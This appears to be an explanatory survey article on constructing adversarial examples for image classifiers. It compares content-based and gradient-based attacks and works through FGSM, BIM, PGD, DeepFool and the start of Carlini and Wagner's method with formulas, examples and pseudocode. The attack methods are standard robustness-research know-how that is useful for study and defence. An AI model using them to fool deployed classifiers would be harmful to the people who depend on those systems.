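# Content-based and gradient-based methods for constructing adversarial examples

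## What an attack on a classifier has to specify

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although its correct label has not changed. The usual setting is image classification, where a model assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows two photographs of a bagel that look the same to a person, but a neural network labels the original a bagel and the altered copy a piano.

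An attack is a procedure that produces such inputs. Researchers use attacks to measure how easily a model fails, and to make models more robust through adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and train the model on them. Content-based attacks alter something visible in a picture, such as its colours, textures, shapes or viewpoint. Gradient-based attacks use the model's derivatives to find the change, which is usually a faint pattern spread over the pixels. An attack can belong to both families, because the first is defined by what changes and the second by how the attacker finds the change.

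The problem is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces early instances to theoretical work from 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters from 2004. In 2013 two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently found that applying gradient optimisation to the attacker's objective produces adversarial examples efficiently. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial example".

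The meaning of "adversarial example" still varies. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) include any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it is based on an existing picture. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a small change to a picture that the model had classified correctly. Content-based attacks meet the broad definition but not always the narrow one, because they start from an original picture and preserve its correct label, but the change need not be small.

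### From pixels to a loss

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The model turns these into one raw score per class, the logit, and a formula known as softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_D$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{d=1}^{D} e^{z_d}}$$

Suppose a model classifies images as cat, dog or fox, and it assigns a photograph of a cat logits of 3, 2 and 0. Softmax gives the cat a probability of about 0.71, the dog 0.26 and the fox the rest. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

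The loss measures how wrong the output is for a given label. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label. In this example, the loss for "cat" is 0.35. If someone alters the photograph so that the logits become 2, 2.5 and 0, the cat's probability drops to 0.36, the loss for "cat" rises to 1.02, and the prediction changes to "dog".

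A gradient-based pixel attack holds the network's weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the picture, whereas training differentiates it with respect to the weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. The attack's derivatives form the input gradient, which has one number per pixel value. If the derivative for a pixel's red value is 0.002, raising that value by 4 brightness steps should raise the loss by about 0.008. This estimate holds only for small steps, because the loss does not change linearly with the pixel values. As in training, one forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to compute all 150,528 derivatives.

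### Measuring the change

The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. Attackers who want it to stay faint need a measure of its size, and for this they use a norm. Take a perturbation that changes four pixel values by 3, 0, −4 and 0:

- The L0 norm counts the values that changed, so it is 2.
- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, which gives 7.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$.
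- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, 4.

The budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change an attacker may make to the input. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a robin that a standard network recognises with 98.23% confidence. A one-step gradient attack with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, which allows each pixel value to change by at most four of the 255 brightness steps, makes the network mislabel the photograph.

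A budget means little without its norm, because different norms can rank two changes in opposite order. Shifting every value in a 224-by-224 RGB image by 4 gives an L-infinity norm of 4 and an L2 norm of about 1,550. Shifting a single value by 200 gives 200 in both norms.

### Goals and access

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label that the attacker has picked. For the bagel, any label but "bagel" would satisfy an untargeted attack, whereas a targeted attack might require "piano". An untargeted attack pushes up the loss for the correct label, and a targeted attack pushes down the loss for the picked label. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) notes that targeted attacks generally need larger distortions and more time.

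Attacks are usually scored by success rate, the share of altered images that the model gets wrong, but papers differ on what counts as wrong. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) compares the new prediction with the model's prediction on the clean image. *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) counts misclassified images, so it compares the new prediction with the true label. The choice can change the score considerably. If a model already mislabels 20 of 100 clean images, an attack that does nothing scores 20% against the true label and zero against the original prediction.

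Separately from the goal, an attack has to specify the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can therefore compute its gradients, as anyone can who downloads an open model. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs, as with a commercial service that labels photographs. Among black-box attacks, NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, where the model returns a confidence for each class, from decision-based attacks, where it returns only the final label. Attacks that use partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its weights, are called grey-box.

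A black-box attacker can also work on a surrogate, a different model that the attacker can inspect, and hope that the result transfers, meaning that it also makes the target err. Some authors use "black-box" only for this situation. The 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues defines the term as having no information about the target, with a surrogate as the only means of attack, whereas NIST also counts attackers who send queries. Results labeled "black-box" may therefore come from attackers with quite different powers.

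### The general problem

Most of the attacks in both families fit one formula. Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct label, $f$ for the classifier and $L$ for the loss. Let $T(x; p)$ be some way of altering the image, with adjustable settings $p$. An untargeted attack looks for

$$\max_{p \in P} \; L\big(f(T(x; p)),\, y\big)$$

where $P$ is the set of settings that the attacker may use. For a targeted attack, replace $y$ with the chosen wrong label and minimise. The attacker rarely needs the true maximum. Any $p$ that changes the prediction will do, and many procedures stop at the first one they find.

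The formula describes the pixel attack when $T(x; p) = x + p$ and $\lVert p \rVert \le \epsilon$. The perturbation $p$ has one entry for each number in the image, and each entry must be small. Li and colleagues give this version, with the L-infinity norm as the usual choice.

Changing $T$ gives a content attack. SemanticAdv, which Hossein Hosseini and Radha Poovendran introduced in 2018, converts the picture to a colour space that separates hue, saturation and brightness. It adds one number to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation, and leaves brightness unchanged to preserve shapes. These two numbers make up $p$. For a rotation, $p$ is a single angle, and $P$ might be all angles between −30 and 30 degrees.

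A pixel attack can make very small changes to an enormous number of values, while a simple content attack makes large changes to one or two, such as the hue or the angle of rotation. A hue shift or a rotation can change the pixels far more than any pixel attack's budget would allow, while the picture still shows a bagel. In the search for an adversarial example, a thousand random guesses cover a two-number range fairly well but cover almost none of a space with 150,528 dimensions, where a derivative is much more useful.

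Nothing in the formula ties gradients to pixels, though. If $T$ is differentiable, the chain rule carries the derivative of the loss back through the altered image to the settings:

$$\nabla_p L = \left(\frac{\partial T}{\partial p}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x'} L, \qquad x' = T(x; p)$$

An attacker with white-box access can use this derivative to find a more effective hue or angle as easily as a more effective pixel pattern.

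The set $P$ is hard to choose because an adversarial example must keep its correct label, and no simple condition on $p$ guarantees this. For example, a handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9, so if $P$ allows that rotation, a model that answers "9" has made no mistake. A norm budget addresses this indirectly by keeping the change so small that the correct label is very unlikely to change. In the 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues write the condition as "$x_{adv}$ is natural", which states the aim but is not something a computer can check. Their method instead limits how far the attack may move the image's latent, the internal code from which a generative model produces a picture, and adds a penalty on the distance from the original pixels.

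An "unrestricted" attack has no norm budget on the pixels. Most content-based attacks are unrestricted in this sense, though they have other kinds of restrictions. Some pixel attacks also have no fixed budget. The well-known method of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner adds the size of the perturbation to the quantity it minimises, so the attack trades size against success and need not stay under a hard limit.

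### What may change, and how the attacker finds it

Besides the attacker's goal and access, an attack must specify what may change, which fixes $T$ and $P$, and the search procedure for finding a good $p$. These last two choices can be combined freely, and published attacks cover all four combinations.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated gradient steps on the pixels. Square Attack also alters pixels. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as proposing random square patches and keeping those that help the attack. ColorFool draws random colour changes for different regions of the picture until the prediction changes. Adversarial Content Attack, the method in the 2023 paper, takes gradient steps on a latent representation and can alter shape, texture and colour together.

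| What may change | Search follows a derivative | Search computes no derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Individual pixels | PGD | Square Attack |
| Visible content | Adversarial Content Attack | ColorFool |

Researchers have changed the row while keeping the column, which is good evidence that the two are independent. The 2026 study by Chen and colleagues took six search procedures from the right-hand column, including Square Attack, all designed for pixels, and applied them to the latents of a diffusion model, an image generator that builds a picture by removing noise in steps. The procedures still worked, and with 720 queries per image, the basic version of the method cut the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.1%. Adversarial Colour Enhancement takes the loss from Carlini and Wagner's pixel attack and minimises it over the settings of a colour filter. This puts it in the same cell as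 Adversarial Content Attack, while ColorFool, which also changes colour, is in the cell beside it.

Some attacks are hard to place in either column. A few query methods nudge the input and estimate the derivative from the change in the target's scores. They imitate a gradient search without computing a gradient, but they fit better in the right-hand column because they need only the target's outputs. The level of access to the target also doesn't determine the column. Adversarial Content Attack computes gradients on a surrogate and then tries its images on other models, so its search is gradient-based even though it treats its real target as a black box.

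The distinction between the columns also appears within the content row. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists six roles that diffusion models play in attacks. The distinction it treats as methodologically significant is whether an attack exploits the diffusion model's gradients or uses the model only to render images.

### Where the names come from

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues used "content" to mean what an attacker must preserve, which is nearly the opposite of its present sense in "content-based attack", where it means the material the attacker works with. Their list of what an attacker might be free to do includes the "content-preserving perturbation", which can change anything as long as the content survives. Their example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops or refilms it to get past an automatic filter. Viewers tolerate the odd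 framing because they still get the match.

That second usage developed at Queen Mary University of London. *EdgeFool* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020), first posted in October 2019, divided attacks into constrained and unconstrained. A month later, *ColorFool* described its method as a "content-based black-box adversarial attack", though its overview of the field still used the headings "restricted" and "unrestricted". *ColorFool* used "content-based" in a fairly strict sense. Its method identifies people, sky, vegetation and water in a photograph and treats each differently, and the paper criticises SemanticAdv for shifting colours without regard to the content of the image.

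The group's next paper in this line, on an attack named FilterFool, divides perturbations into norm-bounded and content-based ones. It lists SemanticAdv as content-based, although the ColorFool paper had criticised that method for ignoring content. "Content-based" had thus widened to cover any attack that works on a property such as colour or structure, whether or not the attack takes account of what the picture shows. The division does not depend on whether an attack uses gradients.

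Other papers have adopted the label "content-based", but not consistently. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, applies it to ColorFool. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) instead classes colour and texture manipulation as "unrestricted adversarial attacks". *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) had already used "unrestricted" for attacks that include a white-box colour attack, and *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) uses it for attacks that subtly modify an image's semantic content. The 2023 paper on Adversarial Content Attack has both "content-based" and "unrestricted" in its title. It also describes its own search as gradient-based, so content-based and gradient-based methods are hard to treat as mutually exclusive.

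The meaning of "gradient-based" is no more settled. Nearly every overview has to classify Carlini and Wagner's attack, but they do so differently. Li and colleagues class it as gradient-based because it uses derivatives of a loss with respect to the input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-recoverable Adversarial Examples*, class it as optimisation-based and reserve "gradient-based" for faster methods that step along the gradient. Their remaining group, generation-based, covers attacks that train a second network to produce perturbations. Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2022), in *LADDER*, class it as decision-based because it aims to change the label. Elsewhere, however, "decision-based" means that the attacker sees only the label, which is not true of Carlini and Wagner's method.

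In *A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision*, Xu, Lu and Wang (2025) argue that existing surveys lack a common standard, and they propose describing each attack on four separate scales: target, knowledge, structure of the perturbation, and bound. Colour and shape attacks can then be "semantic" or "spatial" in structure and "unrestricted" in bound. NIST organises its section on these attacks mainly by access and has no content-based class. Guo and colleagues come closest to the two questions above, because they separate an attack's mechanism (gradient-based or dependent on a generative model) from the domain in which it operates (pixels, physical objects or latents). However, Adversarial Content Attack arguably fits both mechanisms, because it follows a gradient through a generative model.

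The pairing of content-based with gradient-based attacks is therefore a convenience and not a standard taxonomy, since the two terms answer different questions. It makes sense in practice because people who say "gradient-based attack" without qualification usually mean one that perturbs pixels. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) calls gradient-based attacks the most widely studied kind for classification, and every example it gives perturbs pixels. In the contrast with content-based attacks, "gradient-based" refers to the attacks in the top left cell of the table.

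## Using the gradient to change pixels

A deep network's loss is so irregular that finding the exact worst perturbation within a size limit would take too much computation, so attackers approximate it. Szegedy's group used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) explains that the optimiser minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's L2 norm and the loss for a chosen wrong label. The attacker repeats the run with different weights until an image fools the model. This worked on AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, but the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls the search "time-consuming and impractical".

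*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the optimiser with a formula that needs only one gradient, in order to make adversarial examples quickly enough to use throughout training.

### One step along the sign

The formula comes from treating the loss as linear near the original image. Write $\delta$ for the perturbation and $g$ for the input gradient at $x$. Then

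$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The first term is fixed, so the attacker has to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every $|\delta_i|$ at or below $\epsilon$. The L-infinity bound limits each pixel value separately, and each value has its own term in the sum, so the attacker can treat the values one at a time. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $+\epsilon$. If it is negative, the best choice is $-\epsilon$. Putting these choices together gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

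$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

The predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, the budget times the L1 norm of the gradient. In practice, the attacker also clips the perturbed image to keep every pixel value in the valid range.

Taking the sign of the gradient discards the size of each derivative, so a pixel value with a derivative of 0.002 and another with a derivative of 0.00002 both move by the full budget. An L-infinity bound limits the change to each value separately, so changing one value leaves the others just as much room to change. The attacker therefore has no reason to make a smaller change where the gain is small.

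An L2 bound makes all the values share one budget, and it then pays to spend more where the derivative is larger. The best perturbation points along the gradient itself:

$$\delta = \epsilon\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

If three pixel values have derivatives of 0.003, 0 and −0.004 and the L-infinity budget is 4, the sign step changes them by 4, 0 and −4, for a predicted rise of 0.028. This perturbation has an L2 norm of about 5.66. An L2 step with the same norm changes the values by about 3.4, 0 and −4.5. Its predicted rise is slightly larger, at 0.0283, but it changes the third value by more than the L-infinity budget allows.

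*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the L2 version as the "Fast Gradient L2" method. Another variant, Fast Gradient Value, adds the raw gradient without rescaling it. According to the 2017 survey, this puts no constraint on individual pixels and can produce larger local differences.

The targeted version of FGSM uses the loss for the chosen wrong label and subtracts the sign step instead of adding it.

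### Why faint changes add up

A linear model shows where the power of the sign step comes from. Suppose a model scores a 32-by-32 colour image, which has 3,072 input values between 0 and 1, by multiplying each value by a weight and adding up the results. Every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. The gradient of the score is just the list of weights, so the sign step raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.031 to the score, and together they add

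$$3072 \times 0.1 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 9.6$$

Now choose the signs at random. Each value still moves by 8/255, so the perturbation is just as large in every norm, but about half the changes raise the score and half lower it. They mostly cancel. The total has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.1 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.17$$

The sign step is about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as strong as random noise. For a one-standard-deviation change in the score to reach 9.6, random noise would have to change each value by about 443 brightness steps, but the whole range is only 255. The ratio grows with the size of the picture and is about 388 for a 224-by-224 colour image.

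Random noise rarely lines up with the harmful direction, so a classifier can cope with ordinary camera noise and still fail on an adversarial perturbation that is no larger. For the same reason, training on random noise gave almost no protection against the attack in a control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues. They trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise of the attack's size added to the pixels. Depending on the kind of noise, these networks misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

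### The panda and the linear explanation

The best-known adversarial example comes from the same paper. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, correctly labels a photograph of a panda. After an FGSM step with a budget of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest brightness change that an 8-bit image can store, GoogLeNet labels the photograph a gibbon with high confidence, although people see no difference between the two pictures.

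The attack also worked at scale on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With a budget of 0.25, it raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. This budget allows each pixel to change by up to a quarter of the brightness range. The changes are plainly visible, but people can still read the digits because the original images are almost entirely black and white.

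Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave too linearly, not because they are extremely nonlinear, as researchers had speculated. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train, and a linear model with enough inputs can be fooled, as the 3,072-input example shows. Logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, is a clean test because FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation within the budget. On a logistic regression model that distinguishes 3s from 7s, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that the success of the same formula on deep networks is evidence that these networks also behave linearly.

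Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument accounts only for the change in the score. Adding pixels to a picture increases the change, but it increases the score in the same proportion. They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by about 51. For each size they trained a linear classifier and found the perturbation length that made it misclassify 99% of the test digits. The L2 norms were 4.6 and 31, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having more inputs had not made the classifier easier to fool.

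They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. One class of images has a black right half, the other has a white right half, and the left half is random noise in both. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and give the pixels on the right equal weights. To change the classification, an attacker has to shift the right half past grey, at which point a person would classify the image differently too.

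Whether a shift of 9.6 changes the 3,072-input model's classification depends on how far the scores are from the threshold. If the threshold is zero and the signs of the weights have nothing to do with the picture, typical scores are about 3 in either direction, so the shift is large enough to reverse the classification. If all the weights are positive and the model separates black images from white ones, the two scores are 0 and 307 and the threshold is about 154, so the shift changes nothing. High dimension explains why the sign step beats random noise, but not why the threshold is close enough for the step to cross it. Tanay and Griffin's explanation is that a classifier's boundary can tilt along directions in which the training images hardly vary, until it lies close to the data.

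In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested more directly whether networks are linear over the distance between an image and its FGSM version. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions and the network is linear within each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed exactly which regions the straight line between the two images passes through. The line crossed many regions, whereas it would have stayed in one if the network were linear over that distance. It also typically crossed more regions than a line of the same length in a random direction. The gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

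These measurements rule out the literal version of the linear explanation, but they are consistent with FGSM's success because the attack needs much less than linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves point out that the perturbation only has to be large enough and have a positive dot product with the gradient. The first gradient can have enough of the correct signs even when it is a very poor estimate of how fast the loss will rise.

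Researchers still disagree about the cause, as two recent papers acknowledge. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that the linear theory does not easily explain why attacks with several steps work better than attacks with one. They propose that the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class extends in far too many directions, so that any picture lies close to every class. For a standard network on 3,072-value images, they measured about 3,060 dimensions for this set, compared with roughly 20 for natural images of a class. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other.

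### Several small steps

If the gradient changes along the way, the natural remedy is to compute it again. A loss with only two pixel values shows what this can gain. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to the two values, with a budget of 8 for each, and let the loss be

$$L(a,b) = 1 + \frac{3a - b + ab}{100}$$

The last term makes the loss curved, because the effect of changing one value depends on the other. At the original image the derivative is positive for $a$ and negative for $b$, so FGSM moves to (8, −8) in one step. The loss there is 0.68, down from 1.00 at the original image, so the attack has improved the model's answer.

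Suppose the attacker instead takes steps of size 2 and recomputes the gradient each time. The first step moves in the same direction as before, to (2, −2). There the derivative for $b$ is positive, so the second step increases $b$ and reaches (4, 0). Both values then rise until they reach the limit at (8, 8) on the sixth step, where the loss is 1.80, the highest value within the budget. The small first step had the same error as the large one, but the attacker could correct it. With a budget below 1, the single step would have been best, because the curved term hardly matters over such a short distance.

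Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this procedure as the basic iterative method (BIM). It starts at the original image and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big( x_t + \alpha\, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The clipping moves any value that has gone too far back to the nearest one allowed, within $\epsilon$ of the original and within the range from 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by one brightness step at a time and set the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$. For a budget of 8 this gives ten steps, enough to reach the limit with two to spare.

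They compared the methods on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose 1,000 classes include many dog breeds. Even with a budget of 2, FGSM cut accuracy roughly in half on the 50,000 validation images. Accuracy then stayed about the same until the budget reached 32, and fell further only as the perturbation began to destroy the picture. One would expect this if the first gradient is a good guide only over a short distance. BIM produced finer perturbations and fooled the model more often for budgets below 48.

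Kurakin and colleagues also used a targeted version, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet often produces dull mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another. They took as the target the class that the model considered least likely for the original picture, and stepped down the loss for that label:

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big( x_t - \alpha\, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y_{\text{target}})\big)\Big)$$

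In samples of 102 images with a budget of 16, accuracy was 36.3% under FGSM, 28.4% under BIM and 1.0% under the least-likely-class method. Each method was tested on a different sample, so small gaps mean little, but the gap between the least-likely-class method and the other two is far too large to be chance. That method lowered accuracy the most even though it aims for a particular label, which is harder than causing any mistake. These figures count every image that lost its correct label as an error, whether or not it received the target label.

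### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognised the iterative method as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard technique for constrained optimisation. It is called "descent" even though an untargeted attack increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. "Projection" moves a point that has left the permitted set back to the nearest point inside it. Under an L-infinity budget this is the same clipping that BIM uses, while under an L2 budget the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation until its length equals the budget.

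Their version starts from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image. In pseudocode, with `eps` for the budget and `a` for the step size:

```
repeat for each restart:
    z = x + random values between -eps and +eps
    clip z to the valid pixel range
    repeat for each step:
        g = gradient of loss(f(z), y) with respect to z
        z = z + a * sign(g)
        clip each value of z to within eps of x
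        clip z to the valid pixel range
    if f mislabels z: return z
return "no adversarial example found"
```

A targeted attack replaces `y` with the target label, subtracts the step, and stops when the model predicts the target label. The procedure is BIM if it starts at `x` and has no restarts, and FGSM if it also takes only a single step of size `eps`. BIM and PGD differ in starting point, but people often treat them as identical, as Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) remark in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements BIM as PGD without the random start.

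The starting point matters because a curved loss can have several peaks. In the two-pixel example, both derivatives are negative at (−5, −5), so a run that starts there ends at (−8, −8), with a loss of 1.48. This peak is lower than the one at (8, 8), so the attacker would want to try again, but it might still be high enough to fool the model. A run from the original image would never reach it, because the gradient there points the other way. Mądry and colleagues observed such cases in real networks, where some successful perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. A random start also helps when the loss has a small peak right next to the clean image. *Make Some Noise* (2022) describes this problem in some adversarially trained networks, where the nearby peak makes FGSM step in a useless direction.

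The number and size of the steps must suit the budget. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 with steps of size 2. A value that starts at one end of its permitted range needs eight such steps to reach the other end, so their 7-step runs could stop just short of it, while their 20-step runs had steps left to change direction. They kept using the gradient's sign because it makes the step size simpler to choose, since a step of 2 moves each value by 2 whether the gradient is steep or shallow.

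### What the extra steps buy

Each step requires one forward and one backward pass, and restarts multiply the number of passes. A run of 100 steps with 20 starts needs up to 2,000 gradients per image, while FGSM needs one. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on the model.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) attacked a small classifier of clothing images. The network classified 91.6% of clean images correctly, but none of 10,000 images under a 20-step attack with three restarts. When Durgule recorded the path of each attack, the failures clustered at the first update. Later steps still raised the loss before it levelled off, and successive gradients pointed in increasingly different directions, which supports recomputing the gradient at each step. This was one small network on simple images, so the pattern may not carry over to larger networks.

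The extra steps matter more against models trained to resist attacks. Mądry and colleagues attacked such a network on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. The network had 98.8% accuracy on clean images.

| Attack | Gradients per image, at most | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
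| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The strongest attack produced an error rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.4% for FGSM, so testing this model with FGSM alone would have made it seem much safer than it was. On CIFAR-10, a similarly trained network had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that restarts help most attacks, not just PGD, especially against models trained for robustness.

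The returns diminish quickly, and Mądry and colleagues investigated why. For each of several images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at peaks about as far apart as random points within the budget, yet the losses at those peaks were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better peaks than PGD, and they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, where "first-order" means that the attacker uses only first derivatives.

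The experiment supports this for the networks tested, but it cannot rule out rare, much higher peaks that 100,000 runs missed. It also assumes that the gradients are informative. Some later defences that looked strong under PGD failed under AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020.

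## How gradient-based attacks differ from one another

Most other gradient-based pixel attacks differ from PGD in their goal, norm, loss, step direction, step size or starting point. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) observe in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that most attacks are small variations on one technique and tend to fail together.

### The largest loss or the smallest change

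PGD is a fixed-budget attack, because it looks for the largest loss within a set budget. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction:

$$\min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert_p \quad \text{such that the model mislabels } x + \delta$$

One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the model's accuracy at every budget, while PGD has to be run separately for each budget. Suppose a model classifies five images correctly, and the smallest perturbations that fool it have norms of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9. Its accuracy is then 60% at a budget of 3 and 20% at a budget of 7.

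The minimum-norm problem is harder to solve than the fixed-budget problem, as *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) explains. Simple arithmetic can bring a perturbation back within a budget, but there is no equally simple way to move an image across the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the model's prediction changes. Attackers have found several ways to handle this difficulty.

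### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from a case with an exact answer. A linear classifier for two classes computes a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and picks the class by the sign of the score, so its boundary is flat. The smallest L2 perturbation goes straight to the boundary:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w$$

If the weights are 3 and 4 and the score is 10, the perturbation is (−1.2, −1.6). It lowers the score by 3.6 + 6.4 = 10 and has a length of 2.

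Because a deep network's decision boundary is curved, DeepFool approximates the network linearly at the current image, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats the process from there until the prediction changes.

With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own boundary. Write $z_0$ for the logit of the class that the model originally predicts, $z_k$ for the logit of another class, and $w_k = \nabla z_k - \nabla z_0$ for the difference between their gradients. The estimated distance to the boundary with class $k$ is

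$$d_k = \frac{z_0 - z_k}{\lVert w_k \rVert_2}$$

DeepFool picks the class with the smallest distance and moves that far in the direction of $w_k$. Suppose the cat photograph has logits of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for fox, and one unit of movement can close the gap to dog by 0.5 or the gap to fox by 3. The dog boundary is then 2 units away and the fox boundary is 1 unit away, so DeepFool moves towards fox even though dog has the higher logit.

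The attacker doesn't choose a budget or step size, because the estimated distance sets the length of each step. In the experiments, fewer than three steps were usually enough. The steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so the attack then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to cross it. For the L-infinity norm, each step follows the sign of $w_k$, which makes it an FGSM step with a length chosen for the individual image. The result may not be the smallest possible perturbation, because each step is based only on the boundary that is nearest at that point.

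Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and with the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy's group on six networks. FGSM's perturbations were between 3.5 and 25 times as large as DeepFool's in the L2 norm. That comparison favours DeepFool, because FGSM is designed for the L-infinity norm and used one perturbation size for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. In the L-infinity norm, FGSM's perturbations were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's. The L-BFGS attack's perturbations were much closer in size to DeepFool's, but it took more than 50 seconds per image on one CIFAR-10 network, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool.

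The choice of attack also affected conclusions about training. The same group fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images and measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. The FGSM measurements exaggerated the effect of the training and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the kind of weighted sum that the L-BFGS attack minimises. They tested seven losses and three ways of keeping pixel values valid. The L2 version of their attack minimises

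$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot h(x+\delta), \qquad h(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

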